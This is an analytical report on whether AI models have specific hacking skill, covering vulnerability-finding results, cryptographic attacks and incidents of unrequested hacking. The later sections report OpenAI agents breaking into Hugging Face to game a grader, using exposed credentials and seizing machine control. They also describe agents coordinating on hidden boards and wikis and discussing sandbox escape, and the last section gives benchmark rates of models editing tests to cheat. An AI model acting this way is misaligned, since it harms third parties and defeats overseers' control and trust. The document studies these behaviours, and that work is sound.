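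Chacko and colleagues think that written procedures added little because the tools already gave good feedback. The agent could try something, see within seconds whether it had worked and correct itself. This is close to the easy-checking explanation of hacking success. If they are right, the procedures should help more when the tools return messy, unstructured output, which could be tested. They acknowledge that the challenges may simply have been too easy.

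Even a precise finding that a manual doesn't help would leave the dispute about cyber-specific skill open. The model may have already learned the manual's contents in training, or it may be able to solve the tasks by general reasoning without them. Repeating the experiment with a model whose developer had filtered offensive security material out of its training data would help to separate these explanations. If the manual made up for the missing training, that would be good evidence that security knowledge matters.

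### Very small models

Tests on small models can help show how little ability a model needs for a simple piece of hacking. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Kimi K3, by comparison, has 2.8 trillion. The researchers used the models without any extra training.

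Each model had to write two kinds of program that an attacker might use after breaking into a computer. One lists the contents of directories, and the other creates a backdoor, a hidden way back in. The researchers asked for each program in Python, which is extremely common in training data, and in Lua, which is much rarer. They also varied the task descriptions.

Success did not increase linearly with model size. The way the researchers described the task affected success more than other changes to the prompt did, and describing it as an algorithm often gave the best results. With that description and a few examples, the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, succeeded within five attempts every time at three of the four combinations of task and language, and 99.2% of the time at writing the backdoor in Lua.

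Across the models, the results differed significantly between Python and Lua. The program's purpose is the same in both languages, so the difference must come largely from how well the models know each one, which is ordinary programming knowledge. Breaking the job into an algorithm has a similar effect because it does some of the planning for the model. For jobs like these, success depends on general coding ability and on how much of the planning a person has already done.

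This supports the general-capability explanation only for very simple tasks. Listing directories is hardly hacking, and many legitimate programs do it. Rewording a request won't supply the knowledge needed to find a new flaw in a browser engine.

### The missing experiment

A proper test would start from one base model and train four versions of it. One would get both security data and security tasks, one only the data, one only the tasks and one neither. To keep the total amount of training equal, the researchers would replace any missing security data with other technical writing, and any missing security tasks with other tasks that a program can score just as reliably. Without equally reliable scoring, a version trained on security tasks might do better at hacking just because it had more practice on tasks with clear feedback.

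With refusals switched off, the researchers would then give every version matched problems of the kind described earlier, in which a model must either exploit a fault or explain and repair it. Suppose security training raised success from 40% to 60% on the hacking problems and from 50% to 55% on the repair problems. In log-odds, these gains are about 0.8 and 0.2. The difference of 0.6 would be an estimate of the cyber-specific skill that the training added.

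The test would need to be much larger than Moonshot's seems to have been. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90.5% to 81%, the researchers would need about 200 tasks per version, though fewer might be enough if every version attempted the same tasks. Harder tasks would also help, because a model that already solves 90% has little room to improve. The researchers should also train at least some of the versions more than once, because two training runs can turn out differently by chance.

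Even this design would not measure the effect of what the base model had already learned about security. To measure that, a developer would have to filter the data from the start of pretraining, which is expensive for a large model. A smaller model would be cheaper, but every version of it might fail the hard exploit tasks, in which case the experiment would show no difference between them.

A much cheaper experiment is possible now because Moonshot has already trained K3.1 Pro with and without the security material and compared the two versions at hacking. Running both on a few hundred ordinary coding tasks would show whether the security material made the model better at hacking in particular or at programming in general.

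## What work on real software and cryptography shows

A company searching its own products for flaws doesn't know how many there are or how hard they will be to find. Since early 2026, dozens of organisations have used Claude Mythos Preview and rival models for such searches. Their reports show what the models can do outside a test, but usually leave out how much searching it took to find the flaws.

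### Firefox

According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. Earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Of the flaws Mozilla published as examples, one was 15 years old and another was 20. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month during 2025.

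These figures are about finding flaws, not exploiting them. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits. It rates a flaw by how the program crashes and assumes a determined attacker could exploit it. Firefox also runs each website in its own sandbox, so an attacker would usually have to combine several flaws.

Mozilla judged Mythos Preview "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. Mozilla had found no category of vulnerability that people could find and the model could not. It had also seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. It expects this to continue because engineers design software like Firefox so that people can reason about it.

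This judgement deserves some weight, since Mozilla has spent years studying top researchers' work and its engineers had to fix each of these bugs. But Mozilla was working with Anthropic and had a reason to tell a hopeful story about hundreds of security holes in its own product. It also did not give human researchers the same code and amount of time.

The rise from 22 flaws to 271 isn't a fair comparison of the two Claude models either, because Mozilla's setup also changed. After the first fixes, Mozilla built its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and ran many copies of it at once. Even with Opus 4.6, the new harness found many previously unknown vulnerabilities. Mozilla credits the improvement to both better models and better harnessing, and doesn't separate their effects.

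### Counting flaws in other software

Mozilla's results are part of a much larger effort. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. After a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

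By October, Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure came from a survey of some partners, and outsiders can't check it because partners often fix their own software without announcing each flaw. Anthropic sells the model and several partners sell security products, so they benefit from high totals. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

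Anthropic's searches of open-source software are easier to check because the company publishes a running record. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared that record with an audit by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. The table gives the main figures for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
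| Checked findings that the firms judged valid | About 6,000 (94.2%) |
| Findings reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers had patched | 629 |

The 94.2% applies only to the one-sixth of findings that the firms checked. It also counts duplicates, and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix, as valid. A duplicate shows that the model found a real flaw, but not that it found one others had missed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted more than 1,600 duplicates, up from two in September.

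VulnCheck also treated the small number of fixes as a failure. Its figure of 217 leaves out many patches that maintainers released without telling Anthropic. Even 629 is a small share of the total, but this mainly reflects how long people take to check, report and repair flaws, so it is weak evidence about the model's ability to find them.

The model was much less reliable at judging how serious a flaw was. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but agreed with the severity rating for only 62.4%. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity (2026) found a similar gap in later data. Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings, so they agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high and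 critical ratings.

Mythos Preview did much worse on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's developers audit it heavily and had already run other AI scanners on it. The model reported five flaws, but only one was real, and its severity was low. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that the model was better at finding issues than earlier tools. According to VulnCheck, the curl project later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still awaiting assessment.

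Epoch AI based its view that earlier models were already good at finding flaws partly on the first curl result. That result may also mean that curl had few serious flaws left. Either way, a count of new flaws depends heavily on how thoroughly other people and tools have already searched. Mozilla's count of 271 partly reflects the backlog of flaws in Firefox.

### Insight or patience?

Early users saw the main gains in speed, scale and working exploits, which partly reflect a model's ability to sustain long searches. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*.

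But patience alone doesn't explain the Firefox results. Mozilla had long used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing is almost pure trial and error, and it missed some of the flaws the models found. In one case, a web page could cause an error by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table with an unusual setting. A fuzzer is very unlikely to produce that combination by chance, but someone who reads the code can see that the number of rows might become too large for the space reserved to store it.

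Reading code this carefully is also an ordinary programming skill. Many of the Firefox flaws were mistakes in managing memory, and a model that understands what a program does could notice them without thinking like an attacker. Another flaw is better evidence of security knowledge. It let an attacker who had already taken over the process that displays a website send an image to a more privileged part of Firefox for decoding. The attacker could then use a second flaw, in the image decoder, to escape the sandbox. Spotting this means asking which inputs an attacker controls and which parts of the program trust them, as security researchers do. Still, Mozilla published only twelve examples and called the selection somewhat arbitrary.

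Being able to check suspected flaws easily also helped. Mozilla's early trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false alarms to be practical. With the new harness, a model can write and run a test for a suspected flaw and drop the idea if nothing happens, though it still has to think of a flaw worth testing.

The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. If so, the ability to recognise a flaw is fairly common among models, and the stronger ones may mainly be better at searching large amounts of code. But recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already pointed to the right code. A model that called every piece of code vulnerable would also flag every real flaw, so AISLE's result means little without the false-alarm rate.

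A skill specific to hacking is more likely to show up in exploits. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack. To do this, an attacker has to notice the bugs and also see what each one makes possible and how the next could build on it. Neither company has shown how often the model tried this or how often it succeeded, so the exploit benchmarks remain the better evidence.

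### What people still contribute

People made many of the decisions in these searches. At Mozilla, they helped choose which files and functions the models examined. Engineers adapted the system to Firefox, removed duplicates and decided what to do with each finding, and more than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort. But in the core instruction, they simply told the model that a piece of code contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and write a test. So people mostly contributed knowledge of Firefox and of where to look, and did not have to explain how to hack it.

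Other companies also depended on experienced staff. About 30% of the models' findings at Palo Alto Networks were false positives, though the share fell as the company taught the models about the software they were searching. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, warned that frontier models make plausible but wrong claims so often that unreviewed output is "worthless". It got better results when it required checkable claims and had the system check them than when it told the models to be careful. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, told Axios that the models worked best with mature teams and a good harness.

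These companies sell security products and expertise, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the value of skilled people. Most of their accounts also date from April and May 2026, and later models may need less help. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took over AISI's hardest simulated network without human guidance.

If a security expert decides where to look and which findings are serious, some of the hacking skill belongs to the expert, and the model may mainly be reading code. A study could measure the expert's share by giving the same model and harness to security researchers and to ordinary programmers. If both groups found the same number of serious flaws, security expertise would matter little to the search. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks pointed out that attackers already have this expertise, so needing human direction may not hold them back much.

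### Weaknesses in cryptography

A mathematical discovery can break cryptography without any hacking in the usual sense. Much of the encryption used online relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from a large enough product. The encryption system RSA depends on this difficulty. Nobody has proved that recovering the primes must be hard, and people trust RSA because decades of attempts to break it have failed.

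Someone who found a fast solution could read protected messages without finding a software bug or breaking into a network. A model with exceptional mathematical ability could therefore produce a major security result without any cyber-specific skill.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other improves on earlier attacks against a seven-round version of 128-bit AES, a very widely used cipher that normally scrambles data in ten rounds. Neither result affects systems now in use. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the HAWK research took the model about 60 hours.

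Anthropic described these methods, so other people can examine them. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme for a few hours and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but a human expert often has to check that the theorem was stated correctly. The AES attack built on an existing line of attack, so knowledge of cryptography probably contributed alongside general mathematical ability.

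On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not immediately threaten the public. Newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

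The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. But in a joint notice the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat.

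A mathematical weakness can be important to researchers and still useless to an attacker. Suppose a new method reduces the work of finding a 128-bit key from 2¹²⁸ guesses to 2¹⁰⁰. That is about 270 million times less work, but a computer making a billion billion guesses a second would still need about 40,000 years. The hurried move to new standards suggests that the December weaknesses are more serious than this example, or that officials expect further advances, but it doesn't show how an attack would work.

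Two separate discoveries are less likely to be luck than one would be, but they don't show how much of the work the researchers did, how many attempts failed or whether either model had special training in breaking ciphers. If the same models did just as well on equally hard mathematics outside cryptography, mathematical ability would probably be enough to explain the results. Withholding the methods may be sensible for safety, but it prevents outsiders from judging how much specialist knowledge the discoveries required.

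### The searches that found nothing

Companies announce the flaws they find but seldom mention the searches that fail. Suppose a strong model finds a new flaw in one of every 100 searches, and a weak model in one of every 1,000. If a company runs the strong model 3,000 times and the weak one 300,000 times, it will find about 30 flaws with the strong model and 300 with the weak one. The weak model will look ten times better unless the company also publishes the number of searches.

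The missing numbers also make it hard to test Epoch AI's suggestion that higher spending could explain much of the recent rise in reported vulnerabilities. Across 21 organisations, high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model credits through Project Glasswing, but it is unclear how much of that each organisation spent.

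Mozilla published an unusual example of the models failing. Human researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering basic objects that other parts of the program rely on. Mozilla then made those objects unchangeable by default. It found in its logs that the models tried this kind of escape many times and that the new design stopped them. This shows that repeated attempts can fail against a well-chosen defence, but Mozilla did not say how many attempts the models made or what they cost.

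The age of a flaw is also a poor measure of how hard it was to find. The 20-year-old Firefox bug was in the code for XSLT, an old technology for transforming documents that few websites use. It may have survived because hardly anyone was looking there. Another flaw was in code that people inside and outside Mozilla had already fuzzed extensively, which is better evidence that it was hard to find, at least by fuzzing.

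Whether attackers exploit a flaw is a poor guide too. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or the number may be low because Anthropic reports flaws privately so that maintainers can fix them first. If that works, few should ever be exploited.

To make these results useful for the dispute, a company would have to record every search, including its cost, human help and false reports. It should also run an older model on the same version of the code with the same harness and budget. A human security team should get the same code and budget. If the team quickly found most of the same old flaws, neglect would explain the flaws' survival better than difficulty would.

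The overlap between the two lists would also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose the human team finds 40 flaws, the model finds 100, and 20 are on both lists. The model has found half of the team's flaws. If it has also found about half of all the flaws, the code contains roughly 200, of which 80 are on neither list. The true total is probably higher, because the team and the model will tend to find the same easy flaws.

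Even this comparison would not separate hacking skill from skill at reading code. To separate them, the company could also have the model and the human team search the same files for ordinary bugs that don't affect security. If the model's advantage over the team were much larger for vulnerabilities than for ordinary bugs, that would be evidence of cyber-specific skill.

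## Hacking that nobody asked for: the record of real incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that nobody had asked them to attack. This is the best-documented case of unrequested hacking. By contrast, when Mozilla and Anthropic's other partners searched software for flaws, people chose the targets and asked the models to look. The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to two explanations for unrequested hacking: that impossible tasks cause it, and that cyber framing does.

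### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, where each task assigns a flaw to exploit. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They report that, starting on 8 July, about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board on an internal OpenAI server to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its own task was impossible, and it asked for help in its first message.

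About 700 of these agents joined the attack. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that were already exposed on the internet. Over the next three days, the agents used exposed credentials and software flaws to get into the company's production systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

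About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many of them reasoned that a grader would fail them unless they appeared to have used the assigned flaw, so they looked for information about how the grading worked. But OpenAI's version of the test did not check which flaw an agent had used. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts.

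The instructions did not call for any of this. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, whose author also wrote Epoch AI's newsletter article on the attack, quotes the benchmark's usual prompt, which says that the exploit "must rely on the given vulnerability". Many agents also noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

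It is therefore hard to argue that the agents hacked Hugging Face because they thought someone had told them to. Anyone defending the framing explanation has to argue something subtler, that working on a hacking task made the agents more likely to think of further hacking or to find it acceptable.

### An ability that tests had already shown

The attack used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, but it may not reflect a sudden leap in hacking ability. As Epoch AI pointed out the day after OpenAI's disclosure, GPT-5.6 Sol had already found several new vulnerabilities in widely used software and mobile devices during Irregular's tests. Several benchmarks had also shown models combining exploits to gain more and more access, as the agents did at Hugging Face.

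Epoch AI wrote this before anyone outside OpenAI knew how many agents had taken part. The benchmarks it cites mostly measure agents working alone, so they had shown that models could do this kind of hacking, but not what hundreds of agents could do by sharing their discoveries. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

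The attack is also poor evidence of cyber-specific skill because so many agents took part. Suppose each of 700 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a particular flaw. If their attempts are independent, at least one agent will find it about half the time and can share it with the others on a message board. The group can therefore succeed even if nearly every agent would fail alone.

Even if Epoch AI is entirely right about ability, its argument doesn't explain why the agents used that ability against Hugging Face.

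### The case for difficulty

OpenAI's strongest evidence for difficulty comes from the tasks the agents discussed. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model across many attempts, yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these.

If the agents discussed 100 tasks, 93 would be unsolved and seven solved. That is 47% of the 198 unsolved tasks and 1% of the 700 solved ones, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. This ratio doesn't depend on how many tasks the agents discussed, but because the 93% is rounded, it could be anywhere from 44 to 51.

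Some of this difference may come from running time rather than a greater inclination to cheat. An agent stops when it solves its task but may keep working for days if it can't. If every agent has the same small chance of finding the board in any given hour, one that runs ten times as long is roughly ten times as likely to find it.

OpenAI's figures on reasoning effort fit this account. The company varied how much its agents could reason, in some cases allowing far more than its products do, and participation in the message board rose with the amount. But time probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that concluded their task was impossible and then began looking for a way to cheat.

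The 198 unsolved tasks also haven't been proved impossible, and some may just be too hard for the models that have tried them. But the designers' earlier estimate implies that about 270 to 360 tasks are impossible even with standard defences switched off. If OpenAI ran the test with defences on, as *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* suggests it may have, even more would be impossible.

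Oddly, the designers' estimate of impossible tasks is higher than OpenAI's count of unsolved ones. The designers may have been too pessimistic. The numbers may also differ because the designers count a task as impossible if the assigned flaw can't lead to a working exploit, whereas OpenAI may have counted any correct answer as a solution. In *ExploitGym*'s tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the assigned flaw for only 120 of them. Some of OpenAI's 700 solved tasks may therefore be impossible through the assigned flaw but solvable through another. In that case, the 47-to-1 ratio compares tasks that no model had solved in any way with tasks that at least one model had solved in some way.

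A more serious limitation is that all 898 tasks are hacking tasks, so the comparison can't measure the effect of cyber framing. If framing made agents ten times as likely to stray on every task, the ratio would still be 47. The result is good evidence that difficulty matters among hacking tasks, but it is not evidence that framing is irrelevant.

Difficulty by itself was not enough to make agents join the board, either. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents that week. If there were 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had tasks that no model had ever solved. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board were among those 4,400, nearly three quarters of the 4,400 never joined. Some of those that didn't join may have had too little time to find the board, but evidently many agents faced an unsolved task without taking part.

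### The case for framing

Wijk and colleagues found that all or nearly all the agents in the attack had ExploitGym tasks. This seems to favour the framing explanation, because if being stuck on a task were enough to cause the behaviour, agents stuck on other kinds of work might have joined too.

After the findings came out, one reader online was surprised that no other agents had used the board. Another replied that ExploitGym had drawn the models' attention to hacking by telling them to hack, that its instructions implied a grader would check the agents' methods, and that far too many of its tasks were impossible. This explanation is plausible, but it includes both of the rival causes. Every agent on the benchmark had a hacking task and a substantial risk of getting an impossible one, so we can't tell from the attack how much each cause contributed.

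The way Wijk and colleagues selected their data could also have produced this finding. They found most of the agentsʼ records by searching ExploitGym runs, which would have missed agents doing anything else. To check, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each to its author. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board that week, so the concentration of ExploitGym agents seems to be real.

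The finding is still little evidence about framing without a base rate. Suppose 95% of the agents that could reach the board were working on ExploitGym, which is quite possible with tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents running at once. Then about 95% of the participants would have ExploitGym tasks even if the kind of task made no difference. The missing figure is how many agents with other work could have reached the same server and didn't join.

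At OpenAI's request, Wijk and colleagues also considered whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. They said that impossible tasks made agents search widely for ways to cheat. They also said that the tasks involved flaws in existing software, so agents often tried to download other versions of it or look up known exploits. That led them towards the internal server that supplied software packages, where the message board was.

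This last point suggests that hacking tasks happened to send agents to the place where other agents were already cheating, which is a different explanation from the idea that a cyber setting makes a model think of hacking. A task to repair old software, with no mention of attackers, might have sent them there too. If so, part of the apparent effect of cyber framing comes from needing to download software.

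Wijk and colleagues could not test any of these explanations by experiment. OpenAI had locked away the research model, so they could not give it an impossible office task and see what it did. The agreed scope also excluded the causes in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, and it redacted some details of how it had trained the research model. Those details would help show whether the behaviour was a learned habit.

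Another problem was that many agents' records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often uncritically adopted the reviewed agents' point of view. Their account of what happened is still much better than OpenAI's word alone, but their answer about the benchmark's role is an interpretation of the agents' reasoning, and they call it preliminary.

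### Tasks that had nothing to do with hacking

OpenAI's agents had misbehaved before July on tasks that nobody had presented as hacking. The spreadsheet case described earlier is one example, and OpenAI's report includes several others.

On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not access. It left a note on the internal server asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, another agent in the same training experiment needed the same file. This agent was allowed some internet access, and after its ordinary searches failed, it used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for the file there.

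In another training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site. The site had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had far more power over the machine than it needed, used this to gain full administrative control, and changed the time. In a fourth case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. The agent found a weakness in the setup that gave it access to the original, which it then copied.

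A much larger incident involved agents doing web research. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarises an investigation by four outside researchers. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents used public wikis, mainly a dormant German one, to exchange answers to a research test. They made about 13,000 edits in one week in June. Their messages suggest that the tasks had a time limit, which would make ready-made answers useful.

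*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that agents posted on the wiki under 3,700 different names. Some posts discussed ways to break out of the sandbox, attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators. Fortune (2026) compared the wiki to the message board in the Hugging Face attack, because agents used both to share ways of cheating on OpenAI's tests. But a second Fortune article (2026) says researchers believe two separate groups of agents were involved. The agents on the wiki had permission to use the web and did not need to escape a sandbox to reach it.

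| Assigned task | Presented as hacking? | Possible in the intended way? | What agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, July | Yes | Often unclear, and probably not for many tasks | About 700 attacked Hugging Face |
| Spreadsheet | No | No, the files were out of reach | One tried to compromise an internal server |
| Work needing a protein file | No | Apparently not, without the file | One asked other agents for it, and another used an exposed credential |
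| Social media post | No | No, the site could not set the time | One took administrative control of the machine |
| Recreating a software library | No | Probably, but it may have been hard | One gained access to the original and copied it |
| Web research | No | Apparently, within a time limit | Many shared answers on public wikis |

These cases rule out the strongest form of the framing explanation, that a model breaks into something only when it is given a hacking task. The agent with the social media post took over a machine during ordinary office work. The cases also count against the idea that a model hacks only when its task is impossible. Nothing suggests that the web research was impossible, and the agent with the software library could presumably have worked out the program's behaviour from the tests it was allowed to run.

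These cases don't show that framing has no effect. The most damaging case by far was the one that began with hacking tasks. But it also involved far more agents than the cases in May, and many of them ran for days while sharing what they found, so its severity may have little to do with framing. The wiki case also involved many agents, but most of what they are known to have done was post answers where they shouldn't have. They also discussed an attack on a wiki, which is much less serious than carrying one out.

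It is also unclear how often agents on ordinary tasks behave this way. OpenAI found its cases by searching the records of millions of past runs for misbehaviour. It says faults in its systems make it difficult to ensure that every training task is solvable, so many other agents probably got stuck on ordinary work. If only one in a thousand agents with a blocked spreadsheet tried to break into a server, the effect of a blocked task would be real but small. Nobody can compare the rate with the rate among hacking tasks without knowing how many agents reported the problem or gave up.

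The list of known cases is also incomplete. Outside researchers discovered the wiki incident and published it in September. Willison quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks, and that attempts within the company to investigate more widely had met resistance. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Within days, volunteers were finding more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A count of known incidents would therefore reflect where people have looked as much as which tasks cause the behaviour.

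### Habits learned in training

The models' training could have caused both their behaviour on the blocked office tasks and the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that changed the time on the post and the one that copied the software library both received a reward for it, which makes such behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that this kind of probing beyond a task's limits became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model.

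We would expect this increase if the model was learning a habit, but greater capability could also explain it, since the model was presumably improving during that run. The simplified agent described earlier compares its chance of success by the intended route with its chance by some other route. Training may have raised the second chance, so the model could have probed more often because probing had started to work, without becoming any more willing to do it.

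More specific evidence is that OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when an earlier message board was in use and agents had an unintended way of reaching the internet. The model may have learned that such things existed and were worth looking for, which would help explain why agents in separate sandboxes found such an unusual way of communicating in July. Willison similarly suggests that, in the case of the wikis, training may have taught later agents which site to visit.

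Learned habits make the cases without cyber framing harder to interpret. A model trained on thousands of hacking tasks may learn that looking for a weakness in its environment often works when it is stuck, and then do the same on a spreadsheet task it can't complete. The blocked task would then be triggering behaviour learned from hacking. A model could also learn from faulty office tasks that getting round restrictions works, and then try it on an impossible hacking task.

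The original ExploitGym tests suggest that models respond differently to the same situation. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging that the assigned flaw could not be exploited. In a few other runs, agents reached the same conclusion but then looked for new weaknesses. All the models had the same set of tasks and the same cyber framing, so neither can explain why some gave up and others carried on. Training is the obvious explanation, although the models also ran in different agent programs. A weaker model might also stop because it can't think of anything else to try.

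OpenAI trained its research model to be highly persistent and reports that the model rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. Persistence helps with tasks that are hard but possible, but if a task is impossible, an agent that won't give up can only try unintended routes.

### The influence of other agents

OpenAI's training had also rewarded agents for working together when they had a tool for it, and the company thinks this habit spread to situations where they had no such tool. Once the attack had begun, agents seem to have influenced each other very strongly. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly took part, though some may have joined only briefly. Agents sent each other assignments and often put the group's interests ahead of their own scores. In the sample of 100 participants, the classifiers found that 25 had joined at least partly because of an assignment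 or a division of labour, and 21 because they wanted to help the others.

Task difficulty may therefore have mattered mainly at an early stage. It strongly predicts which tasks came up on the message board, and probably which agents went looking for a way to cheat. But when nearly every agent on the board joins an attack, differences in task difficulty can't explain much about who takes part.

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. The evidence supports a role for all three, but "rare" is harder to accept, since OpenAI's agents had been improvising ways to communicate since May on tasks unrelated to ExploitGym. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had a general tendency to do this.

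The 700 participants aren't 700 independent observations of how an OpenAI model behaves when it gets stuck, because the agents influenced each other so much. Nearly all of them ran on the same model, and they read the same messages. If the first agent to find a way into Hugging Face had not shared it, most of the others might never have tried. To estimate how often such an attack would happen, a researcher would have to run many groups of agents, with no communication between groups, and count the groups in which an attack began.

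## Experiments on why models hack or cheat

We cannot separate the effects of cyber framing and impossible tasks in the Hugging Face attack. An experiment can keep most of a situation fixed, change one part of it and count how often the model then behaves differently. Several teams have run such experiments, mostly by changing the instructions or evidence they gave a model.

### Coding tasks with no honest solution

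*ImpossibleBench* takes ordinary programming tasks that don't mention security and makes them impossible. The tasks come from two existing benchmarks. LiveCodeBench has short, self-contained problems, while SWE-bench involves repairing larger programs. Each task has a written description and a set of tests for the finished code, and a language model alters the tests to contradict the description. In the "one-off" version, it changes a single expected answer, so that a test might require a prime-number checker to reject 7. In the "conflicting" version, it adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

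The strictest instructions tell the agent to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent that passes the tests has therefore cheated, for example by editing them. All the models are from 2025.

| Tasks | Instructions | Share of tasks on which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict | GPT-5 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48%, o3 39% |
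| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict | GPT-5 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser | GPT-5 66%, Claude Opus 4.1 55% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict | GPT-5 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict | GPT-5 1%, o3 33% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Looser | GPT-5 92%, o3 over 85% |

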